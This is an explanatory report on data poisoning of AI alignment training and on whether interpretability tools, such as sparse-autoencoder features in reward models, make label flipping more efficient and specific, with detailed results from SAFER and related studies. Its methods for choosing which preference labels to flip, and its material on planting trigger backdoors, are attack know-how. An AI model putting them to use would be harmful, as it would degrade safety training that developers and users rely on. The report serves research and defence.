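# How interpretability tools can make data poisoning of alignment training more precise

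## Alignment training, data poisoning and the tools for looking inside models

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the web. In the later stages, which make up the alignment pipeline, developers train the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, using smaller and more carefully chosen data. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, and it has produced tools that connect a model's behaviour to internal patterns and to particular training examples.

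A method that ranks training examples by their effect on safety will help people corrupt a dataset as much as it helps them clean one. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a single score for both, reversing the labels of the top-ranked examples to weaken safety and deleting the bottom-ranked examples to strengthen it. Without such a ranking, an attacker has to pick examples at random, by reading them, or with a cruder score. The ranking's usefulness depends on how each stage of training uses examples and on who can access them.

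### The alignment pipeline

Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. If a prompt asks for help with a crime, the good response is a refusal. SFT makes the good responses more probable by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. The model learns only by imitation, since the data contain no worse responses for comparison.

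A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled better. In an invented example, the prompt asks how to get past the lock on a neighbour's back door while she is away. Response A declines and suggests phoning her, response B explains how to force the lock, and a labeller marks A as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a human labeller chooses between them. The labeller is now often another model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in language-model security research, lists this practice as a source of wrong labels even when nobody is attacking.

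Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. Only the difference between the two scores matters.

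Flipping a label swaps the two responses in that line without changing their text. Suppose the reward model has already learned from other pairs to score A at 2 and B at −1, a difference of 3. With the correct label, which prefers A, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair barely changes the model. With the flipped label, the loss is about 3.05. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the pair changes the difference in scores. The correct label raises the difference with a strength of 0.05, while the flipped label lowers it with a strength of 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. (When training starts and the two scores are about equal, correct and flipped labels have equally strong effects.) A flipped pair therefore does more damage than a deleted one. Whether it changes which response the model ends up preferring depends on how many correctly labeled pairs about similar requests counteract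 it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the model towards high-scoring responses. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model keeps the responses close to the kind the reward model scores accurately. Because the scores come from the reward model and not from a person, any fault in it carries over into the final model. An attacker who has altered only the preference pairs therefore affects the assistant indirectly, through the reward model.

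Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes out the intermediate step. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can pursue the same objective by training the assistant on the pairs themselves. The loss keeps its form, but in place of r it has

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

which measures how much more probable the model now makes a response than the reference model did, usually the SFT model; β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to that reference. Rafailov and colleagues also worked out the gradient, and found that each pair counts for more the more wrongly the model currently orders its two responses. That weighting is sensible when the labels are honest. A flipped label on a pair the model already orders correctly looks like a serious mistake, and it gets close to the maximum weight.

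Current pipelines combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three parts of a typical recipe. Some reinforcement learning now replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, describes this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This kind of training uses no preference labels, so an attacker cannot poison it by flipping them.

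An outside attacker could in principle affect Amazon's Rufus-Air training pipeline without dealing with Amazon, though there is no sign that anybody has done so. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages in series: SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use, and a final stage against a reward model. The SFT data are 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, which the team used as released. Only the last stage assesses final responses for harmful content. It takes its prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores that dataset's labels, and scores the responses with a reward model that the team downloaded. Flipping labels in that dataset would therefore not directly affect the last stage, but flipping labels in the data used to train the downloaded reward model might affect it substantially.

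### Poisoning, jailbreaking and editing weights

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what they target. Evasion attacks manipulate the input to a trained model, model attacks tamper with its parameters or structure, and poisoning attacks corrupt its training data.

Jailbreaking is a form of evasion. A user words a request so that the model answers something it should refuse, but the model's weights don't change. Editing the weights directly is more powerful, but the attacker must have the model file, and someone who has it may not need training data at all. A data poisoner alters the training data, and the developer's own training run then changes the weights. The result is present in every copy of the model, including copies whose users type nothing unusual. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley,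 Staley and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes data poisoning from what it calls model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

Data poisoning attacks differ in what they change and what they aim to do. Label flipping changes only the label. A clean-label attack changes the text but leaves a label that a human reader would still call correct, which makes the attack harder to notice. Other attackers write whole examples from scratch. Some attackers want the model to refuse less in general, while others want a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoor that switches off refusals works rather like a jailbreak installed in advance. Every attacker has a poisoning budget, the number or share of examples they can poison, and Fendley and colleagues define an attack's efficiency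 by how much it achieves relative to the amount of data it alters.

### Who can reach the data, and what they can see

| Position | What this person can alter | What this person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page or comment | Text that may enter pretraining | Public filtering tools; not the final corpus or the model |
| Contributor to a shared SFT dataset | Whole prompts and responses | Their own examples, and whatever others have published |
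| Annotator | Labels on the pairs assigned to them | Those pairs |
| Publisher of a dataset or reward model | Everything in the release | All of it, plus any open model trained on it |
| Fine-tuning customer | Their entire fine-tuning set | Outputs of the resulting model; the weights only if they are open |

Web authors are the most numerous potential poisoners and have the least control over what a model learns. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of comments planted there survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments then survived filtering, for an overall chance of about 0.13%. That is small, but about twice Wikipedia's share of the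 documents in one large open corpus. Alignment training then weakens the effect. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of several sizes. After clean SFT, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%.

Fewer people can reach the later stages of the training pipeline, but those who can have more control. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on these stages work, but assume access that an ordinary web author does not have. Even people with some inside access may see little. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which contributors to a crowdsourced dataset see neither the target model nor anyone else's records, so they plan on a surrogate, a proxy model they can inspect. (They aim to extract private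 data, but someone attacking safety would have the same lack of access.) Fine-tuning customers have the advantage of coming last, after safety training has finished, because later training can undo earlier training.

Later training can also undo an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT by altering 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 out of 4,500. Before preference training, the model complied with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Clean DPO or clean PPO brought that rate close to zero. But in the PPO pipeline, the backdoor came back when they also flipped labels in the reward model's data, even though flipping those labels alone had very little effect. They conclude that testing one stage at a time understates the danger. The experiment is also a reason to be careful with any claim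 about a poisoned dataset made before the rest of the pipeline has run.

Hardly any of these positions gives an attacker white-box access, the ability to read the target model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input). Most of the tools below need this access, so unless the target's weights are public, an attacker has to run them on a proxy model and hope the results carry over.

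### Three kinds of tool

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of looking inside a network. Researchers can take the network apart, for example with sparse autoencoders, and then ask what the parts do. They can also start from a concept and use probes to look for whatever corresponds to it in the network. Training data attribution traces back from the model to its training data.

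A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes as input the activations at one place in a model, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, x. Its encoder turns them into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. That is the sparse code. Its decoder rebuilds the original from z as closely as it can, giving x̂. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, penalises a code with too much in it. Each entry of z is a feature, a pattern that tends to go with a recognisable concept. On the response that declines to help with the neighbour's lock, an SAE might return a strong value for a feature that goes with polite refusal, a weaker one for a feature about houses, and zeros for almost everything else. The names are not part of the output; a person or another model supplies them after reading the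 texts on which each feature is most active.

Anyone can try this on some open models, because researchers have published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, among others. The features are less reliable than their names suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also fail to activate where it should. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead.

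Directions and probes are simpler. To find a direction in activation space, the user takes two sets of texts that differ in one respect and subtracts the model's average activations on one set from its average on the other. The tool then returns a single number for any new text, measuring how far its activations lie along that direction. Arditi and colleagues built a refusal direction in 2024 from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Adding this direction to the activations can make the model refuse more, and removing it can make the model refuse less, which is evidence that the model uses it. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained on labelled activations to predict whether some property is present.

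Probes can be very accurate. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model with a planted backdoor and built a probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. None of these examples contained the backdoor's trigger, but the probe scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results, because a probe shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it.

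Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Each example gets a score, so the examples can be ranked. The simplest related method searches the training data for word-for-word matches. Given a short biography of Celine Dion written by a model, a tool called OLMoTrace returned the runs of words that also occur in the training text. Other methods, including influence functions, estimate how the model would change if an example counted for more or less, and they can find relevant examples that share no wording with the output. In one example from the survey, a model translated into Chinese a few English sentences about playing frisbee with a dog, and the method picked out a bilingual document about a pop singer's career. Scores of this kind are estimates that become less reliable as approximations accumulate over a long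 training run.

### One preference pair, seen from outside and from inside

If the pair about the neighbour's lock were in a dataset of 100,000 pairs, an annotator who wanted a less safe model could mark B as better. The dataset's publisher could do the same to this pair and any number of others. A contributor to the SFT data could not change the pair, but could add an example in which a similar question gets a helpful answer. A fine-tuning customer could add such examples after everyone else had finished. The author of a web page could affect only the pretraining text, which the model learns from before it is trained on the pair.

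Reading the pair is enough to see that it concerns safety, but the dataset may hold ten thousand pairs like it, and reading does not show which few hundred matter most. An SAE could be used to compare the features active on A with those active on B and show how sharply the two responses differ on the features linked to refusal. A refusal direction would reduce that comparison to two numbers. Both methods describe how a model represents the text, so using them to predict the effect of training on it requires a further assumption. Attribution estimates the effect of training itself, but it takes much more compute and leaves more room for error. The three methods may rank the pairs differently.

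A defender can run the same comparison on the finished dataset. A pair is worth checking if the rejected response has many refusal features and the preferred response has none, although honest annotators sometimes reject a refusal because it was unnecessary.

Ranking pairs by influence also helps only an attacker who can choose which pairs to flip. The annotator gets pairs in small batches and can flip only those, so the ranking helps little unless the batches happen to include some of the most influential pairs. The publisher holds all 100,000 pairs and can flip the most influential ones first.

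## What "more precise" means, and how much poisoning needs no inside view

A poisoning attack might be called "precise" because it needs few altered examples, changes only the intended behaviour, or uses altered examples that look normal. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so anyone who claims that interpretability makes poisoning more precise has to specify which one they mean.

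### Efficiency, specificity and ordinary-looking data

A simple ratio captures efficiency:

efficiency = change in the targeted behaviour / number of poisoned examples

Specificity is how far the change stays confined to that behaviour:

specificity = change in the targeted behaviour / change in other behaviour

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer questions about breaking into houses, and can alter the dataset of 100,000 preference pairs that includes the one about the neighbour's lock. (The numbers here are invented.) If she flips 200 pairs chosen one way, refusals of break-in questions fall by 40 percentage points and refusals of other harmful requests fall by 20. If she flips 400 pairs chosen another way, break-in refusals again fall by 40 points, but other refusals fall by only 4. The first attack is twice as efficient, because it lowers break-in refusals by 0.2 points per flipped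 pair rather than 0.1. The second is five times as specific, since break-in refusals fall 10 times as much as other refusals, compared with twice as much in the first attack.

The best attack depends on the attacker's position. An annotator who handles only 250 pairs is limited to the 200 flips. A publisher can flip as many as she likes, but she may expect the developer to test the model on a broad set of harmful requests, where a 20-point fall would be hard to miss but a 4-point fall could be mistaken for noise.

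A backdoor is specific if the model behaves normally without the trigger and if the trigger changes only the planted behaviour. Researchers often report only the first condition.

How ordinary the poisoned data looks is harder to express as a ratio, although one could count how many altered examples a human reviewer would accept. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) attacked models that take images as well as text. It made changes to the training images that were meant to be too small for people to notice, and left every prompt, response and label correct. After DPO on data with 2% poisoned pairs, a small Qwen model identified pictures of Donald Trump as Joe Biden 79.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% when the attack just swapped the labels on pairs about Trump. The two methods were within three percentage points of each other on two other tasks, which were making the model misread the colour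 of a car and of a traffic light. Altering the images therefore gained almost nothing in efficiency, but a reviewer who checks the labels would find nothing wrong.

Uplift is how much a tool improves an attacker's results beyond what was possible without it. It should be measured against the best method that does not look inside the model, at the same poisoning budget. In another invented example, random flips lower refusals by 10 points, flips chosen with a cruder score lower them by 25, and flips chosen with an interpretability tool lower them by 30. The tool's uplift is 5 points. Comparing it with random flips would give 20 points, but the attacker could have gained 15 of those with the cruder score.

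### What attackers achieve without looking inside

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data and used it to train 22 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using DPO. In one attack, they added a trigger to the prompts in 3% of the pairs and rewrote the preferred responses to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Trump. In the other, they added a trigger and swapped the labels on 5% of the pairs to make the model's responses worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty.

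The results depended heavily on the model. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger made Qwen1.5 14B mention the subject 82 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and Yi-1.5 9B less than one point more often. Larger models were not consistently safer. The label-swapping attack lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12. Without the trigger, most poisoned models scored within two points of clean ones.

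With the trigger present, the stronger attacks did more collateral damage. Fu and colleagues had another model compare each model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Clean Qwen1.5 14B won on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the version poisoned to insert mentions of Trump won 26% of the time. The attack barely affected Phi-2, and its win rate did not fall. These results cover only a handful of models, but they suggest that crude preference poisoning could be made more specific.

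Poisoning can also be made more efficient without interpretability. Depending only on the wording of the trigger, the success of the Tesla attack on Llama 3 8B ranged from about 5 points to 97. A researcher who compared an interpretability tool with the weakest of those triggers could report a large uplift that a different phrase would have provided without the tool.

Attacks on pretraining data need few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training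 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Researchers had usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made attacks on large models look much harder than they were in these experiments.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a planted behaviour more relevant to alignment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused when the trigger was missing, and usually when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead. Testing similar phrases is a useful way to measure specificity, because an imprecise backdoor would respond to anything unusual.

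These results also show that effect per poisoned document is a weak measure of efficiency, because it varies with the number of documents. An attack may fail with 100 documents and work with 250. In PoisonBench, the frequency of the inserted subject rose roughly exponentially with the poisoned share of the data. When the subject was Tesla and the model was Llama 3 8B, each extra percentage point multiplied that frequency by about four. A fair comparison therefore measures effects at the same poisoning budget, or the budgets needed for the same effect.

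The gibberish attack is far from a working attack on an assistant. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits its summary to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive alignment training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests this in models that run commands on a user's computer. Its poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, and all later training was clean. When a chosen word appeared in a file path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% on the largest model. The success rate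 stayed above zero down to a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but the high success rates came with far more poison.

Poisoning can be harder with preference data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the PoisonBench set-up and poisons 10% of the pairs. The attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Yet after training, both models ranked the attacker's response above the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. DPO rewards the difference between two responses, so a model can learn to rank a bad response higher without becoming likely to write it.

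An attacker can also target a specific topic by reading the preference data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that finds the preference pairs about a chosen topic and flips some or all of their labels, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for that topic. An interpretability tool that picked out the same pairs would not make the attack more precise.

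### Where interpretability begins

Several ways of choosing what to poison fall between random choice and a full analysis of a model's features, and it is not obvious which of them count as looking inside the model.

The simplest attacks use a model's output scores. *RLHFPoison* (2023) uses a clean reward model's scores to choose which labels to flip, aiming to make an assistant write longer responses. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clean preference data and ranked the pairs by how strongly the model preferred the better response. They flipped the labels on the top-ranked pairs, and DPO weights these flips most heavily.

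Pathmanathan and colleagues report that flipping 0.5% of the pairs, chosen by score (about 212 out of 42,537), planted a backdoor roughly as well as flipping 4–5% at random. Their figures for Llama 2 7B support this on only one of two measures. GPT-4 rated the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and in the longest training runs it gave 3.42 for 0.5% chosen by score and 3.43 for 4% chosen at random. On the other measure, based on a reward model, the score-chosen attack reached 2.46, while random flips reached 3.02 at 4% and 4.26 at 5%. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more flipped pairs, and flipping 25% chosen by score did about as much as flipping 50% chosen at random.

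The best pairs to flip differed among the three models in the study. Llama 2 7B shared almost none of its highest-ranked pairs with Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Those two shared 22% of their top 0.5%, far more than expected by chance, so an attacker with a proxy model could get some of the benefit.

Using gradients requires more access to the model, but it did not produce a better attack in tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues. A gradient describes how training on an example would change each of the model's weights, and computing it requires the weights themselves. Ranking pairs by how closely their gradients matched the average beat random choice but did worse than the plain score. When they used gradients to narrow down a set already chosen by score, the attack usually got weaker at small budgets.

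This may be partly because their average gradient was not aimed at any particular behaviour. Jian and Yang compared each candidate's gradient with the direction that would produce the attacker's goal. Choosing altered images this way raised success by six or seven points over choosing at random from the same pool. Most of the attack's strength came from the alterations.

A different approach is to work out the best set of flips mathematically. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, start from a property of the preference loss. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and −1, the correct and flipped labels pulled in opposite directions, with strengths of 0.05 and 0.95. The swing between them is 1, and it is always 1, because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1 for any difference m. In a simplified kind of model, called log-linear, this means that flipping pair i shifts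 the gradient by a fixed vector, vᵢ, however far training has gone. The attacker's problem is then to find the smallest set of flips for which

sum of vᵢ over the flipped pairs = −g

where g is the gradient that the clean data would produce at the model the attacker wants. If the vectors add up to −g, the two cancel, and training settles on the attacker's model.

The same mathematics limits the attacker. Yang and colleagues prove that the number of flips must be at least ‖g‖ / 2β, where β is the constant in the DPO loss, so a more distant target tends to need more flips. They also give conditions under which no set of a given size can work. Their tests on real preference data were small, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. In each test, they first picked a set of flips, then defined the target as the result of making them. The tests therefore show that an algorithm can recover a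 small set known to exist, but not that small sets exist for targets an attacker would care about, or that the method carries over to a full language model.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to real models in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They started from the flips that RLHFPoison chose and used the activations just before a model's final layer to look for a smaller set with the same effect. This cut the number of flips by 8–13% on one dataset and 20–30% on a larger one. In some cases, the smaller set also made the attack weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini on the larger dataset, the number of flips fell by 30%, but the gain in response length fell by half, from 55% to 27%, so each flip achieved less than before, whereas with Llama 2 7B each flip achieved more.

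Finally, an attacker can choose pairs by named internal features, as Shi and colleagues did, with selection by reward score among their baselines.

| Basis for choosing | Example | What the attacker must read | Interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | *RLHFPoison*; Pathmanathan and colleagues | Scores or probabilities of responses | No |
| Gradients aimed at a behaviour | Jian and Yang | Weights | Yes, as a simple form of training data attribution |
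| Optimisation over label flips | Yang and colleagues; Kusaka and colleagues | Gradients or activations | Borderline |
| Named features | Shi and colleagues | Activations, plus labels for the features | Yes |

A reasonable test is whether the method tells its user which internal patterns or training examples produce a behaviour. Output scores fail this test because they show what the model prefers but not why. Optimisation methods are harder to classify. Kusaka and colleagues use activations only as coordinates, without learning what any of them represent. Yang and colleagues come close to attribution because they calculate how each flip affects training. But neither method depends on anything that interpretability researchers have released, so both belong among the baselines for measuring uplift.

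The answer depends heavily on whether selection by output score counts as interpretability. If it does, Pathmanathan and colleagues have already shown that interpretability cuts the poisoned data needed for a backdoor roughly eightfold, at least on their GPT-4 measure. If it counts as a baseline instead, a feature-based tool improves on it only if the attack works with less than 0.5% of the data poisoned.

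### If crude poisoning is already cheap

One could object that none of this matters much. If 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size tested, an attacker has little reason to learn about sparse autoencoders to manage with 150. Backdoors are also already highly specific, because the behaviour stays hidden without the trigger, so an interpretability tool could hardly improve on them. In the experiments with command-running agents, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on an ordinary set of test tasks.

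The objection is mostly right for backdoors, but much weaker for attacks that change how a model answers ordinary requests. A backdoor's trigger appears in no clean example, so the clean data don't counteract the poison. An attack without a trigger has to outweigh the correctly labelled pairs about the same requests, which is probably why Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 25% of the data even when they selected examples by score. They consider that share impractical. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof consistent with this, which shows that the number of preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

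An attacker's poisoning budget can also be tighter than it looks. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, about 4% of the comments planted on web pages survived text extraction and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant more than 6,000 comments to get 250 into a corpus, and a comment is usually much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used. Some defences also assume a limit on the attacker. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flips. The fewer flips an attack needs, the higher that limit has to be set.

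Specificity matters because developers test their models before release. A poisoned model that refuses less but also reasons or writes worse gives them several chances to notice a problem. Better specificity removes those side effects, but it cannot hide the targeted behaviour from a direct test, such as a question about break-ins that the model answers by explaining how to force a lock. The attacker gains most when the target is narrow enough for the developer's test questions to miss it. If such a target is a topic, she can find the relevant pairs by reading them, so an interpretability tool helps most when the target is a behaviour that no keyword identifies.

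## Choosing which preference labels to flip by reading a reward model's features

No keyword identifies the preference pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. For example, the preference data that Shi and colleagues used include the prompt "How can I poison the atmosphere in a story?", for which the preferred response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses. An attacker who flipped the labels on every pair containing "poison" would flip this one too, and teach the reward model to favour a refusal.

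Shi and colleagues introduced SAFER in a paper posted in July 2025 and revised in January 2026. The method ranks preference pairs by the features they activate in a reward model. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether an interpretability tool makes poisoning more precise, because it compares SAFER with cruder ways of choosing pairs when each method flips the same number of labels.

### From features to one score per pair

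The method starts with a reward model trained in the ordinary way on safety-related preference pairs. Shi and colleagues trained an SAE on this model's activations, first with general web text and then with the preference pairs, because there was too little safety text to use alone. In the second stage they used only the last token of each sentence, usually a full stop, where language models tend to collect information about the whole sentence. The resulting SAE had 16,384 features.

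Most of those features have nothing to do with safety. To find the ones that might, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

A feature with a large positive s is more active in preferred responses, and one with a large negative s is more active in rejected ones. C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values of s. Suppose C is 100. A feature with h⁺ = 300 and h⁻ = 100 gets 200/500, or 0.4. A rare feature with h⁺ = 3 and h⁻ = 0 would get the maximum of 1 without C, but gets about 0.03 with it.

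A large contrast doesn't prove that a feature concerns safety, because preferred responses may also be longer or more polite. Shi and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the texts that activated each high-contrast feature and asked it to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. They kept only the 32 features rated 5. They also compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human annotators on 100 random features. The ratings matched exactly on more than 80 features and never differed by more than two points.

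Some of the 32 features are associated with protecting personal data or refusing to help with crimes, others with insults or hacking. The sign of s determines whether a feature counts as safe or unsafe. One "unsafe" feature is active on text about avoiding violence and respecting other people. In one of its example pairs, a player asks for tips on backstabbing enemies in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response gives them, and the rejected response refuses, saying that backstabbing is not safe. The feature probably counts as unsafe because annotators reject needless refusals, which talk a lot about safety.

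The last step gives each preference pair a single number:

score = (safe − unsafe, in the preferred response) − (safe − unsafe, in the rejected response)

Here "safe" and "unsafe" are the total activations of the two groups of features, divided by response length so that long responses don't get larger values. A high score means the preferred response is much safer than the rejected one, as measured by the reward model's features.

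Some evidence suggests that the reward model uses these features and doesn't merely contain them. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one safety feature by five, the reward model's scores for preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model whose output is a weighted sum of SAE features. When they changed the weight of a safety feature picked with SAFER's comparison, rewards for good responses to safety prompts went up, while other rewards hardly moved. Both experiments edit a model directly, so neither predicts what happens when a model learns from altered data.

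### One ranking for poisoning and cleaning

Three invented pairs, with invented numbers, show how the ranking works.

| Request | Preferred response | Safe − unsafe, preferred | Safe − unsafe, rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past the lock on a neighbour's back door | Declines, suggests phoning her | 2.8 | −2.4 | 5.2 |
| How long to boil an egg | Gives a time for soft and for hard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
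| Reading a husband's messages without his knowledge | Explains how | −1.8 | 2.3 | −4.1 |

An attacker starts with the first pair, which trains the reward model to score a refusal higher. Flipping its label trains the opposite about as strongly as any single pair can. Flipping the egg pair would not help her weaken safety and might make the model worse at judging ordinary answers. She leaves the third pair alone because an annotator has already given it the label she wants.

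A defender starts at the bottom and deletes the third pair. He has no reason to touch the other two.

Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs is less reliable than flipping the highest-scoring ones, because a reasonable label can also score low. In one real pair from the paper, about using somebody's personal information without getting caught, the preferred response explains how to cover one's tracks, and the pair scores −2.28. In another, about making an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, the annotator preferred a helpful answer to a stiff refusal. That preference seems reasonable, but the pair scores −3.94, so a defender who followed the ranking would delete it before the first pair.

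### What the flipped labels did

Shi and colleagues used about 102,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets, and reward models built on the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels (roughly 510 to 5,100 pairs) and trained a new reward model on each altered dataset. For comparison, they also flipped labels at random and flipped the labels of pairs whose two reward model scores differed most.

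They tested the results on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark where each item is a prompt with a better and a worse response. The reward model is right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The safety section has 740 pairs and the chat section has 358.

| Reward model | Method | Safety, 0.5% flipped | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | Chat, 0.5% flipped | 5% |
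|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B (clean: safety 92.30, chat 89.39) | Random | 93.24 | 91.89 | 92.03 | 92.84 | 91.90 | 84.08 |
| | Reward-based | 89.86 | 86.08 | 82.03 | 77.70 | 88.83 | 57.54 |
| | SAFER | 83.11 | 79.73 | 78.11 | 71.76 | 89.11 | 91.34 |
| 3B (clean: safety 94.86, chat 89.11) | Random | 94.73 | 94.46 | 93.92 | 93.92 | 90.22 | 84.64 |
| | Reward-based | 93.24 | 92.97 | 87.84 | 81.08 | 86.59 | 54.47 |
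| | SAFER | 86.89 | 84.19 | 82.16 | 75.14 | 90.78 | 90.50 |

Random flips barely affected safety, even at a 5% flip rate, and SAFER had a much larger effect. The fair comparison for SAFER is the reward-based method, which needs only the model's output scores.

SAFER lowered safety more per flipped pair than reward-based flipping at every budget, but its lead shrank as the budget grew. On the 1B model at a 0.5% budget, SAFER lowered safety by 9.19 points, or 1.8 points per 100 flipped pairs, while reward-based flipping lowered it by 2.44 points, or about 0.5 per 100. At 5%, the rates were 0.40 and 0.29 points per 100. SAFER's advantage therefore fell from almost fourfold to 1.4-fold on the 1B model, and from about fivefold to 1.4-fold on the 3B model.

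Interpolating between the published figures suggests that an attacker using reward scores would have to flip about 2% of the pairs on the 1B model, and nearly 3% on the 3B model, to do as much damage as SAFER did with 0.5%. To do greater damage, the attacker would need about twice as many flips as with SAFER.

Specificity improved much more. At 5% on the 1B model, the reward-based attack lowered safety by 14.60 points and chat by 31.85, for a specificity of 0.46. It did about twice as much damage to chat, which the attacker wanted to leave alone. With SAFER, safety fell by 20.54 points and chat rose by 1.95, which is seven test pairs and could easily be chance. Dividing by a change that close to zero gives a meaninglessly large ratio, but even if the true change in chat were 3 points, SAFER's specificity would be nearly 7, about fifteen times the reward-based figure. The 3B results are just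 as lopsided, with chat falling to 54.47 under the reward-based attack, hardly better than guessing.

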